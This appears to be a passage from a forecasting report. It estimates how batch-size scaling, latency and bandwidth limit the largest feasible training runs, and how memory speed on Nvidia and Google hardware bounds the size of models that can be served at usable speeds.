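| Batch, as a multiple of the critical batch (own calculations) | Tokens, compared with the minimum | Steps, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 |
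| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

Training at the critical batch size already takes twice the minimum number of tokens. Some researchers use a stricter definition that allows only 20% more tokens than the minimum. On this curve, that batch is one-fifth as large, so critical batch sizes from different papers are not directly comparable.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, from recognising images to playing the video game Dota 2, and found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. The noise scale also grew during training. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) explains that a network first learns obvious patterns, which a few examples reveal, and later learns subtler ones, which take many more. The article predicted that harder tasks and better models would allow larger batches, removing one potential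 limit on the growth of AI systems.

### How fast the critical batch grows

For language models, Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the critical batch depends only on the loss, not separately on model size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a similar argument to predict its growth. It takes more text to detect the remaining errors of a better model, so the critical batch should rise in inverse proportion to the part of the loss that training can still remove. In Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, that part is roughly inversely proportional to the sixth root of compute, so the critical batch should grow roughly as the sixth root of compute. A run with a thousand times the compute could then use a batch only about three times larger.

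DeepSeek's 2024 paper on its first large language models found much faster growth in batch size. A later revision of *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the formula as 0.292 × compute^0.3271, from experiments with 1e17 to 3e20 FLOP. DeepSeek fitted the *optimal* batch, the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat the formula as a rival law for the critical batch. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the two. A developer who wants to finish training sooner may use a batch well above the optimal size, even though training then takes more tokens.

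Direct measurements since 2024 suggest that the critical batch grows at a rate between these two laws. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters to a target loss with many batch sizes, using the 20% definition. When they increased model size and data together, the critical batch grew as the amount of data to the power 0.47. Increasing the data alone, with the model fixed at 302 million parameters, raised it about as much, while increasing model size alone barely changed it (an exponent of 0.087).

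Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, reached nearly the same result with a different method. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of loss against data and used it to find how many tokens were needed to reach a given loss. They then fitted the trade-off between tokens and steps to those points. The critical batch grew as data to the power 0.46–0.5, and the optimal batch as data to the power of about 0.4. DeepSeek's formula implies an exponent of about 0.69 for the optimal batch (own calculation), which is steeper growth than these experiments support. The experiments do suggest that DeepSeek's recommended batches were reasonable at current model sizes, since those batches generally lay between the optimal and the critical batch.

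Two studies find that data matters more than model size. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reproduces this pattern in a simplified mathematical model of training, and *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) finds it in models that fill in hidden parts of their data instead of predicting the next token. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) treats the pattern as established and fits a new loss formula that includes batch size and steps.

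The results in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) are harder to reconcile with these findings. Merrill and colleagues took saved copies of the open OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, from different points in training. They trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, then looked for the largest batch that kept the loss within 0.01 of that from smaller batches. This critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. If it stays level, longer runs gain little more from larger batches. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether their curve is compatible with the growth that the other two teams found.

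They also found that the noise scale underestimated the measured critical batch by several orders of magnitude. The derivation assumes a simpler optimiser than Adam and a loss surface that curves equally in every direction, and neither assumption holds for language models. This weakens the case for the 1/6 law, which rests on the same theory.

The table applies each law to compute-optimal dense models. It contains ranges because Epoch AI gives the constant in Zhang and colleagues' law as 17.75, while Bergsma and colleagues give it as 22.91.

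| Law (own calculations of batch size, in tokens) | Exponent for compute | Run of 3e23 FLOP | Run of 3e26 FLOP | Run of 2e28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss argument, starting from 4.2 million | 0.17 | 4.2 million | 13 million | 27 million |
| Zhang and colleagues, 20% extra tokens | 0.235 | 8–10 million | 39–51 million | 105–136 million |
| DeepSeek, optimal batch | 0.33 | 14 million | 134 million | 530 million |
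| Merrill and colleagues, if the plateau holds | 0 | 17 million | 17 million | 17 million |

The middle exponent has the best support, but applying it to a run of 2e28 FLOP means extrapolating to about 10,000 times as many tokens as the longest runs in Zhang and colleagues' experiments used (own calculation). Real runs are some evidence that batches can go well beyond 4 million tokens. The Apertus team used 16.8 million, the K2-Horizon team 33.6 million and Moonshot 67 million for Kimi K2. The teams may have accepted some waste to save time, so the critical batch may have been smaller.

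Training methods can also shift it. Merrill and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 608 billion tokens, starting with a batch of 4.2 million tokens and doubling it twice as the critical batch rose. After a short final stage, it matched the loss of a run with a constant small batch while taking 43% fewer steps. A run that used 17 million tokens per batch from the start took 75% fewer steps and ended only 0.002 worse in loss. (On questions from standard tests, the small-batch run did slightly better than both.)

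The optimiser may also affect the critical batch. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports almost no change in loss for batches of up to 2 million tokens in a run of 10.4 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues' law gives a critical batch of about 1 million tokens for a run of that length (own calculation). *Momentum in large-batch training* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that one standard form of momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into the next, enlarges the critical batch.

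### The latency limit

Given a batch size, one can calculate how large a training run fits into a fixed time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph did this in 2024 for dense models trained for three months on 20 tokens per parameter. They considered a batch of 4 million tokens and a model with 100 layers.

The first case assumes unlimited money and chips. In the simplified model, each layer consists of two matrix multiplications. A training step must complete both in the forward pass, then two more per layer in the backward pass, before the next step can begin. The multiplications that produce the weight gradients can run in parallel with these, so each step requires four sequential multiplications per layer.

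Each of them takes some minimum time, however thinly engineers slice the matrices. On an Nvidia A100 chip, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured about 4.5 microseconds for even a tiny multiplication with standard software. Messages between chips also take microseconds, so they allow 9 microseconds in total. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. One step takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds.
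2. Three months is 7.9 million seconds, enough for about 2.2 billion steps.
3. At 4 million tokens per step, the model sees 8.8e15 tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, it can have about 440 trillion parameters.
5. Training it takes 120 × (4.4e14)² ≈ 2e31 FLOP.

This is the latency limit. On these assumptions, a developer cannot finish a larger run in three months, however many chips it uses. For a model with 120 layers, Epoch AI gets 400 trillion parameters and the same 2e31 FLOP.

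Close to this limit, the chips would spend most of their time waiting. Keeping them busy takes a full pipeline, and the best case is one layer per stage. The zero-bubble schedule described earlier needs about twice as many microbatches as stages, so 200 for 100 layers. Each chip must carry out 6 multiplications for every microbatch (2 forward and 4 backward, now including the weight gradients). If each takes at least 9 microseconds, a step takes

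6 × 200 × 9 microseconds = 10.8 milliseconds

This is three times the minimum, so the run has a third as many steps, which allows a third as many parameters, about 146 trillion. Compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so it falls ninefold to about 3e30 FLOP (own calculations, matching the paper's result). The run would occupy about 330 million H100 chips at full speed (own calculation).

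### The utilisation cliff

Limited bandwidth makes chips inefficient long before latency does. A chip stays busy only if each multiplication is large enough that the arithmetic takes at least as long as its data transfers. On current hardware, a multiplication that large takes much longer than 9 microseconds.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat a whole server as one unit, because the links between servers are the tightest constraint. Suppose each server holds a square block of weights, d numbers on each side, and processes b tokens at a time. For each microbatch, it performs 6 × d² × b multiply-adds and receives 8 × d × b words from other servers. Arithmetic grows with d² and traffic only with d, so a large enough block keeps the server busy:

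d = 4 × arithmetic speed / (3 × link speed)

A server with eight H100 chips does 3.96e15 multiply-adds per second at 16-bit precision and receives 2e11 words per second. The block must therefore be about 26,400 numbers on each side.

The speed of the server's own memory sets the minimum for b. For every microbatch, the server reads the running total of the gradients for its block and writes it back. It does b multiply-adds for each number it reads and writes, so b must be at least the arithmetic speed divided by the memory speed in one direction, or 591 tokens.

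The smallest efficient multiplication is now

26,400² × 591 / 3.96e15 ≈ 104 microseconds

Replacing 9 microseconds with 104 in the pipeline calculation gives a step of 0.125 seconds. Three months of training then allows 63 million steps and 250 trillion tokens, enough for a dense model with about 13 trillion parameters and a training run of about 2e28 FLOP (own calculations, matching the paper's result). The layout would have 100 pipeline stages, about 91 servers sharing each layer, and about 34 copies of the model. That makes about 310,000 servers, or 2.5 million chips (own calculation).

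The result follows one formula, where "shortest multiplication" means the shortest one that keeps the chips busy:

largest model = batch × training time / (240 × layers × shortest multiplication)

A larger batch reduces the number of steps, and fewer layers shorten each step. Doubling the batch or halving the depth therefore doubles the size of the largest feasible model. It also doubles the tokens that model needs, so compute rises fourfold. The ceiling on compute thus varies with the square of the ratio of batch size to depth, and a modest error in either can change the ceiling substantially. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph claim accuracy only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

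Beyond the cliff, larger runs are still possible but waste more of the hardware. When bandwidth is the constraint, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly as the number of chips to the power −1/4 or −1/3. Ten times as many chips would then do 5 to 6 times as much useful work (own calculation). This decline is gradual, so "cliff" is a somewhat misleading name. Latency sets the hard limit, beyond which extra chips add nothing.

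### The same calculation for a 72-chip rack

For Nvidia's 72-chip racks, the calculation treats the rack, instead of the server, as the unit. The rack row below is this report's own calculation. It uses a 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion operations per second per chip, as in the earlier utilisation table. The other inputs are assumptions, not confirmed specifications: 8 TB per second of memory bandwidth per chip, 50 GB per second per chip between racks (the same as between H100 servers), and links inside the rack fast enough not to be the bottleneck.

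| Unit | Shortest efficient multiplication (own calculation) | Largest efficient run | Dense parameters (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 V100 chips | 395 microseconds | 1e27 FLOP | 3 trillion |
| Server with 8 A100 chips | 89 microseconds | 3e28 FLOP | 15 trillion |
| Server with 8 H100 chips | 104 microseconds | 2e28 FLOP | 13 trillion |
| The same, with 4.5 times faster links between servers | 9 microseconds, set by latency | 3e30 FLOP | 146 trillion |
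| Rack with 72 chips, 50 GB per second between racks | 31 microseconds | 2e29 FLOP (own calculation) | 43 trillion |
| Rack with 72 chips, 100 GB per second between racks | 9 microseconds, set by latency | 3e30 FLOP (own calculation) | 146 trillion |

The H100 has a lower ceiling than the older A100 because its arithmetic sped up more than its links and memory. The ceiling would have fallen again with the newer chips, to about 3e27 FLOP for an efficient three-month run, if they had stayed in servers of eight with the same bandwidth of 50 GB per second. Joining 72 of them in a rack lets nine times as many chips share each multiplication, which raises the ceiling 81-fold (own calculations).

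With these inputs, the rack raises the ceiling about tenfold. Doubling the speed between racks raises it by about another factor of ten, at which point latency becomes the limit. A faster link allows a smaller block of weights, so the ceiling rises with the fourth power of link speed until something else becomes the bottleneck. The 2e28 figure for H100 servers is therefore likely to be too low for newer systems, probably by at least a factor of ten.

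### What the simulation adds

The formulas leave out many details, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also built a simulation. For a run of a given size, it uses scaling laws to work out the model's shape and critical batch size. It then searches the possible layouts for the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. The simulation includes several levels of memory inside each chip, the different networks inside and between servers, and how chips slow down as they heat up. They put the cliff at the point where utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

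For H100 servers, the answer is again 2e28 FLOP for dense models. Changing the hardware gives the following results:

| H100 servers with | Dense models | Sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| Current links and delays | 2e28 FLOP | 7e28 FLOP |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1e29 FLOP | 7e28 FLOP |
| Links between servers as fast as those inside | 4e29 FLOP | 7e29 FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5e31 FLOP | 1e32 FLOP |
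| Unlimited network bandwidth and a tenth of the delays | 9e31 FLOP | 6e32 FLOP |

For dense models, cutting delays alone raises the ceiling on training run size 5-fold and faster links alone raise it 20-fold, but together they raise it 2,500-fold (own calculations). This is because improving one soon leaves the other as the bottleneck. Delays are harder to improve. Epoch AI notes that latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think current technology could perhaps cut it tenfold at most.

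Sparsity has a smaller and less certain effect. With the batch held fixed, the formula divides the ceiling by the sparsity factor (total parameters divided by active ones), because each expert processes fewer tokens. The simulation assumes that the critical batch grows with the square root of sparsity, which exactly cancels this loss in the formula. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph chose that growth rate without direct evidence. Sparse models can scale further than dense ones if the critical batch grows faster than this, and less far if it grows more slowly. The simulation also trains sparse models on 20 tokens per *total* parameter, which is almost exactly the ratio for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (own calculation).

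The largest jump comes from the batch. With growth at DeepSeek's exponent of 0.33, the dense ceiling rises from 2e28 to 3e33 FLOP. Feedback makes the jump so large, because a larger run allows a larger batch, which in turn allows a still larger run. Suppose the ratio of batch size to depth grows as compute to the power α, starting from a reference run. Then

ceiling / reference run = (ceiling with a fixed ratio / reference run)^(1 / (1 − 2α))

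At α = 0, the ratio stays fixed and nothing changes. As α approaches 0.5, the ceiling goes to infinity. The table starts from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's values of 4 million tokens and 100 layers at 3e23 FLOP, and assumes that depth grows as compute to the power 0.135.

| Growth of the critical batch | α | Ceiling by the formula (own calculation) | Ceiling in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to the power 1/6 | 0.03 | 4e28 FLOP | 2e28 FLOP |
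| Data to the power 0.47 | 0.10 | 3e29 FLOP | 3e30 FLOP |
| Compute to the power 0.33 | 0.19 | 2e31 FLOP | 3e33 FLOP |

Epoch AI reports the simulated result for the middle row, which uses Zhang and colleagues' law. That law also starts from a batch larger than 4 million tokens. With the larger batch, the formula gives about 1.6e30 FLOP (own calculation), which is much closer to the simulation.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the 3e33 figure rather optimistic, and the 2025 measurements strengthen that judgement because they do not reproduce DeepSeek's fast growth. The same measurements suggest that 2e28 is too low. For H100 servers, the middle row is the most defensible central estimate, although it depends on extrapolating batch growth far beyond the experiments. Cost would also limit a run of that size. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 1e30 FLOP would cost more than a trillion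 dollars.

### Shallower models

Depth has as much influence on the ceiling as batch size, but researchers have studied it far less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how the balance between width and depth affects a model's performance, so they inferred a rule from the models that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained:

layers ≈ 3.67 × (parameters in millions)^0.27

The rule gives 120 layers for Llama 3 405B, which has 126. For the 13-trillion-parameter model at the cliff, it gives about 300 layers, while the calculation used 100. With 300 layers and a batch of 4 million tokens, the ceiling would fall to about 2e27 FLOP (own calculations).

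But the batch should grow as well. Even under the slow 1/6 law, it reaches 27 million tokens at 2e28 FLOP. With 300 layers, that is about 90,000 tokens per layer, compared with 40,000 in the original calculation (own calculations). The two simplifications therefore roughly cancel, leaving the estimate slightly pessimistic.

The rule only describes the models Hoffmann and colleagues built, and they did not test whether deeper models were worth the extra sequential work. A developer close to the ceiling would have a strong reason to make models wider and shallower, because halving the depth at the same number of parameters raises the ceiling fourfold. Zhang and colleagues enlarged a 151-million-parameter model to 604 million, once by doubling its width and once by quadrupling its depth, and found about the same critical batch size both times. Choosing width over depth therefore seems not to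 reduce the useful batch size, at least in small models. It may still raise the loss, and nobody has measured by how much at the sizes that matter here. Epoch AI considers faster growth in batch size a more plausible way past the latency limit than holding depth constant.

### Testing the assumptions

Most of the engineering assumptions make the ceiling too high. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume chips that never fail or slow down. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a cluster of 2.5 million chips would be interrupted about every 75 seconds (own calculation). They also keep the simplifications about attention and experts described earlier, and assume that nearly all traffic can overlap with arithmetic and that the delay of an all-reduce does not grow with the number of chips. Epoch AI points out that with common software this delay grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number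 of servers.

The calculation uses 16-bit numbers throughout. Moving both arithmetic and traffic to 8 bits would halve the time each efficient multiplication takes and raise the ceiling fourfold. Moving only the arithmetic would cut the ceiling to a sixteenth, because the links and memory would become slower relative to the arithmetic (own calculations).

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is optimistic because the calculation sets the batch at its critical size, and by McCandlish and colleagues' definition, training at that size takes twice the minimum number of tokens. The time limit fixes the number of steps and therefore the total number of tokens, which is about 250 trillion for H100 servers. At 40 tokens per parameter, that is enough for only 6 trillion parameters, and the largest feasible run halves to 1e28 FLOP (own calculations). Using the optimal ratio from Meta's scaling fits,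 about 41 tokens per parameter, would have the same effect.

A developer could also train a larger model on fewer tokens per parameter. With enough chips, a wider model takes no longer per step, so training on 10 tokens per parameter would double the ceiling. Bergsma and colleagues found the same pattern. Large models trained on little data finish first if training time depends only on the number of steps, while small models trained on a lot of data do better if it depends on total compute divided by batch size. Epoch AI dismisses undertraining because it turns compute into capability less efficiently. That is right for large departures from the optimum, but Meta found that loss changes little near the optimum, so halving the tokens per parameter might be worthwhile for a larger run.

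The assumption of three months matters more than it may seem, because the ceiling grows with the square of the training time.

| Change to the calculation for H100 servers (own calculations) | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| None | 2e28 FLOP |
| Six months instead of three | 8e28 FLOP |
| 40 tokens per parameter instead of 20 | 1e28 FLOP |
| 300 layers instead of 100, same batch | 2e27 FLOP |
| A batch of 17 million tokens, the plateau in Merrill and colleagues' tests | 3e29 FLOP |
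| A batch of 34 million tokens, as in K2-Horizon | 1e30 FLOP |

According to Epoch AI, training runs rarely last longer than six months, because the hardware and methods risk becoming obsolete before the model is ready. Extending the run could therefore increase training compute about fourfold, less than the batch sizes already in use could.

All these ceilings also assume synchronous training. DiLoCo lets copies of the model synchronize less often, but it does not shorten the sequence of layers, and it helps here only if the copies together learn from more tokens than a single critical batch would allow.

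## Finding the largest model that can be served at a usable speed

A developer with enough chips and time can train a model that is too slow to use. During training, the chips have the whole text and can work on all its tokens at once. When the model writes an answer, it has to finish one token, or a short run of them, before starting the next. The speed each user sees therefore depends on how long one pass through the model takes, and much of that time is spent reading the model from memory.

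### Why memory limits the speed of generation

The chips must read the model's weights from memory on every pass. A GB200 chip has 192 GB of memory and reads about 8 TB per second, so reading all of it takes 24 milliseconds. If weights filled the memory, the chip could make at most about 42 passes per second (own calculation), no matter how fast it does arithmetic.

Operators process many requests together so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. This makes each token much cheaper to serve, but it removes most of the speed a sparse model gains from leaving experts inactive. One token in Kimi K3 uses 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, but 200 tokens routed at random would use 97% of them (own calculation). The chips therefore read nearly the whole model on each pass, so speed depends on total parameters even though the amount of arithmetic depends on active ones.

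The chips also have to read the cache, which holds the keys and values of earlier tokens. Each request has its own cache, which grows with the length of the text.

How engineers split the model affects the reading time. Within a scale-up domain, all the chips read their shares at the same time, so 72 GB200 chips read their combined 14 TB in the same 24 milliseconds. In a pipeline of two racks, the second rack can't start on a token until the first has finished, so the two racks' reading times add up. Meanwhile, the first rack processes other requests. A pipeline therefore keeps the chips busy and makes room for a larger model, but each user waits longer for every token.

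This limit also applies to training during reinforcement learning, when the model attempts problems and training reinforces the behaviour that earned a good score. The model writes each attempt token by token, so an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 21 minutes at 80 tokens per second and nearly two hours at 15. If every update waits for one such attempt, 90 days allow about 6,200 updates at the faster speed and 1,200 at the slower (own calculations). Developers can run more attempts in parallel, but that enlarges the batch without adding updates. They may still accept slower generation here than paying users would.

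### Deriving the bound

In 2026, Nesov used these facts to calculate an upper bound on the total parameters of a model that generates 80 tokens per second for each request. R is the time it takes to read a chip's whole memory, and N is the number of racks (or servers) in the pipeline.

1. At 80 tokens per second, each token may take 12.5 milliseconds.
2. With multi-token prediction, a cheap extra component guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks the guesses in one pass. Nesov assumes that this triples the speed, which allows 37.5 milliseconds per pass.
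3. Weights fill half the memory. Reading them takes R/2 at each rack, or N × R/2 over the whole pipeline.
4. The cache fills the other half. Only one in N of the requests is at a given rack at any moment, so each rack reads 1/N of its cache per pass. Over N racks, this adds R/2.
5. The total, (N + 1) × R/2, must not exceed 37.5 milliseconds. N + 1 can therefore be at most 75 milliseconds divided by R.
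6. A 4-bit weight takes half a byte. With half the memory available for weights, a rack holds one parameter for every byte of its total memory.

For GB200 racks, 75/24 is 3.1, which allows two racks. A third rack would lengthen the pass to 48 milliseconds and cut the speed to about 62 tokens per second. Two racks with roughly 14 TB each hold just under 28 trillion parameters, which Nesov rounds down to 27 trillion.

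| System | Status in December 2026 | Time to read memory | Memory per server or rack | Longest pipeline | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-chip server | Shipped | 20 ms | 0.64 TB | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| H200, 8-chip server | Shipped | 30 ms | 1.1 TB | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200, 72-chip rack | Shipped | 24 ms | 13.8 TB | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300, 72-chip rack | Shipped | 36 ms | 20.7 TB | 1 | 20 trillion |
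| Rubin, 72-chip rack | Shipped | 13 ms | 20.7 TB | 4 | 83 trillion |
| Rubin Ultra, 144-chip rack | Planned, reportedly delayed | 12–13 ms | 110 TB | 4 | 442 trillion |

GB200 racks can serve much larger models at a usable speed than H100 servers can, because a rack has nine times as many chips as a server and each chip has 2.4 times the memory. On H100 servers, the largest model that can be served has only a tenth of the 13 trillion dense parameters that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's calculation allows for efficient training. Developers can get around this limit by training on older chips and serving on newer ones.

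### Why the newer GB300 gets a lower figure

The GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200 because Nvidia stacked the memory 12 layers high instead of 8. The taller stacks are no faster to read, so reading a full rack takes 36 milliseconds instead of 24, and there is no longer enough time to read a second full rack. The H200 falls slightly below the H100 for the same reason.

The GB300's lower figure comes from the rule that weights fill half the memory, whatever its size. An operator could run the GB300 exactly like a GB200 by leaving a third of its memory empty, with the same 27 trillion parameters at the same speed, so it is no worse for large models.

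Rearranging the sum gives a condition without that rule (own calculation):

weights in the whole pipeline + cache in one rack ≤ time per pass × reading speed of one rack

Both kinds of rack read about 576 TB per second, or 21.6 TB in 37.5 milliseconds. If the cache in each rack takes 6.9 TB, as on a GB200, that leaves 14.7 TB for weights, or 29 trillion parameters at 4 bits. Adding racks provides more space but doesn't raise this limit. Only faster memory or a larger scale-up domain raises it at a given speed, so forecasters should look at a new system's total reading speed before its total memory.

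### The current hardware schedule

The Rubin figure is now based on a real product, since Nvidia announced in November 2026 that its 72-chip Vera Rubin rack "has shipped". *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the platform brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, so Nvidia is delivering it in volume.

The 442 trillion for Rubin Ultra is much less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) describes the plan as of March, which was to release a new rack called Kyber in 2027 with 144 chips, each with four compute dies (separate pieces of silicon) and 1 TB of memory. Nesov had already assumed less memory, 768 GB per chip. By July, SemiAnalysis was reporting that Kyber had been delayed to 2028 because of trouble manufacturing the large circuit board that connects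 its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) adds that Nvidia had cancelled a stopgap made of two joined racks and cut the chip from four dies to two. Nvidia replied only, "Our roadmap is intact."

Memory prices then led to further reports of cuts. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* described designs with as little as 192 GB per chip and an older type of memory. In September, Wang's (2026) *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* reported that Nvidia was moving from 12-layer to 8-layer stacks. In its November statement, Nvidia called the roadmap "on track" but didn't specify which of these designs it would build.

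The table below applies Nesov's method to the reported versions. It assumes that each stack can be read at 3.6 TB per second for the newer memory and 2.75 TB per second for the older, regardless of the stack's height.

| Rubin Ultra version (own calculations, except the first row) | Memory per rack | Longest pipeline | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 four-die chips, 12-layer stacks (Nesov) | 110 TB | 4 | 442 trillion |
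| 144 two-die chips, 12-layer stacks | 55 TB | 4 | 221 trillion |
| 144 two-die chips, 8-layer stacks | 37 TB | 7 | 258 trillion |
| 72 two-die chips, 12-layer stacks | 28 TB | 4 | 111 trillion |
| 72 two-die chips, 8-layer stacks | 18 TB | 7 | 129 trillion |
| 72 two-die chips with 192 GB of older memory | 14 TB | 7 | 97 trillion |

If the reports are right, the largest model that Rubin Ultra can serve at a usable speed in 2027 will have about 100–130 trillion parameters, only modestly more than on ordinary Rubin. The limit isn't higher mainly because of the halved number of dies and the decision to stay with 72-chip racks. Shorter memory stacks barely affect it, since the chips can read through them in less time and the pipeline can be longer, but an operator then needs more racks to hold the same model.

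New hardware also takes time to affect which models people can use. Lockwood (2026) points out in *GTC 2026 recap* that Microsoft had its first GB200 rack running in October 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which it trained partly on such racks, in December 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex, which it trained entirely on them, in February 2026. Nesov allows one year between a system's release and a build-out large enough to serve a flagship model. On that schedule, the Rubin ceiling matters from late 2027, and a Kyber rack that ships in 2028 would matter from 2029.

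Developers who don't depend on Nvidia face a different ceiling. Google's Ironwood chips form scale-up domains of at least 256 chips with about 50 TB of memory. By the half-memory rule, a domain this size can serve a model with about 50 trillion parameters at 4 bits if it can read its memory within 37.5 milliseconds (own calculation). Nesov expected this to give Google and Anthropic an advantage in serving very large models until Nvidia's larger racks arrived.

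### Changing the assumptions

Nesov's calculation includes only the time chips spend reading memory. Real systems are slower because of network delays and arithmetic that the chips cannot overlap with those reads, and Nesov expects perhaps 60 tokens per second from a model with a calculated limit of 80. The other assumptions can change the estimated maximum model size much more.

| Change (own calculations) | GB200 racks | Rubin racks |
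|---|---|---|
| None | 27 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 8-bit weights instead of 4-bit | 14 trillion | 41 trillion |
| Multi-token prediction doubles speed instead of tripling it | 14 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 40 tokens per second | 69 trillion | 207 trillion |
| 20 tokens per second | 152 trillion | 435 trillion |

Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 4 halves the maximum model size, which matters if very large models lose too much quality at 4 bits. Multi-token prediction matters just as much, because without it even a single full GB200 rack would generate only 42 tokens per second.

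The required speed has the largest effect on the maximum model size. Halving it more than doubles that size, because the time spent reading the cache stays the same and all the extra time can go to reading weights. So there is no single size above which models can't be served. A developer could sell a slow, very large model for a few difficult tasks and a faster, smaller one for everything else.

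Price would limit how many people used a very large model even if its speed were acceptable. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that the hardware of the time could serve a model with around 100 trillion parameters at 10–20 tokens per second for about $3,000 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-4o. Erdil guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1–10 trillion parameters that wrote out longer reasoning, since the larger model would cost nearly as much as hiring a person.

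Erdil's 10–20 tokens per second is well above what Nesov's pipeline would allow. A pipeline of H200 servers running a 100-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits would generate only about 2 tokens per second, even with the threefold gain (own calculation). To go faster, chips in different servers would have to read parts of the same layer at once, which Nesov's bound rules out.

### Spreading experts across many servers

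DeepSeek already spreads the experts of each layer across many servers. Its smallest unit for generating text with DeepSeek-V3 was 40 servers with 320 chips in total. All the chips read their experts at the same time, so adding servers shortens the reading time for each layer, which it doesn't do in Nesov's pipeline.

Half the memory of 320 chips with 80 GB each could hold 25.6 trillion 4-bit parameters, 20 times the bound for H100 servers, and the chips could read all their memory in about 20 milliseconds (own calculations). DeepSeek-V3's deployment shows that the method works for a model with 671 billion parameters, which is well within that bound, but not that it works for one with 25.6 trillion.

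Nesov acknowledges that DeepSeek's method breaks the rule but doubts that it suits the largest models. The network between servers delays both exchanges in every sparse layer, so a model with 100 such layers would have 200 delays per pass. These would take up 10 of the 37.5 milliseconds at 50 microseconds each, or 30 at 150 microseconds each (own calculations on assumed delays). Nesov also expects the cost per token to rise. Adding inactive parameters to a model that is already quite sparse improves it only a little, so developers may not think the extra size is worth the trouble.

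That is a reasonable argument about cost, but Nesov says the matter is unclear and offers no measurements. The doubt also applies mainly to models far too big to fit in a few scale-up domains, which means around 400 trillion parameters or more on the hardware planned for 2028. For smaller models, DeepSeek's practice is good evidence that engineers can exceed the bound if they have a reason to. Forecasters should treat the bound as the size at which serving starts to need harder engineering or lower speeds, not as a hard limit.

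### How frontier models shrank and grew again

Until 2023, leading models grew quickly. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. By outside estimates, GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion. Erdil calculated that if the trend since GPT-3 had continued, leading models would have had nearly 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Instead, the best models at that time were probably about a tenth the size of GPT-4.

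Open-weight models are the most reliable evidence because their developers publish the sizes. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both scored better overall than the original GPT-4.

Erdil estimated the sizes of closed models from their speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100–150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil compared these figures with a model of serving costs on H200 chips at $3 an hour, and put GPT-4o at around 200 billion parameters, possibly off by a factor of two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran at about 60 tokens per second for $15, which suggested around 400 billion.

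Erdil attributed the shrinkage mainly to developers' choices. Demand jumped after ChatGPT, so it became worthwhile to train smaller models for longer to make each answer cheaper. Developers also used large models to teach smaller ones (distillation), and had moved from Kaplan et al.'s scaling rule to Hoffmann et al.'s, which favours smaller models. They also wanted fast generation for models that reason at length before answering and for producing synthetic training data.

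Nesov puts more weight on hardware and says serving constrained models most in 2024. The best model size for that year's training compute was several times the 1.1–1.3 trillion parameters that servers could then handle at 80 tokens per second.

The two explanations are more compatible than they appear, because the hardware limit depends on the speed a developer wants. At 125 tokens per second, an H200 server can read about 0.3 TB per token. If half of that is 8-bit weights and the operator doesn't use multi-token prediction, the model can have about 150 billion parameters (own calculation on assumed settings). That is close to Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o. OpenAI could have served a larger model more slowly, but there was little room for one at the speed it chose.

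Claude 3.5 Opus may be a model that Anthropic trained and then found not worth serving. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, everyone seems to agree that Anthropic trained it and decided not to release it, but accounts of why differ. Bloomberg and The Information reported disappointing performance, while SemiAnalysis said Anthropic preferred to use it to improve smaller models. Both may be true, since a dramatically better model would have found buyers even at a high price. The case is therefore weak evidence for a limit on serving.

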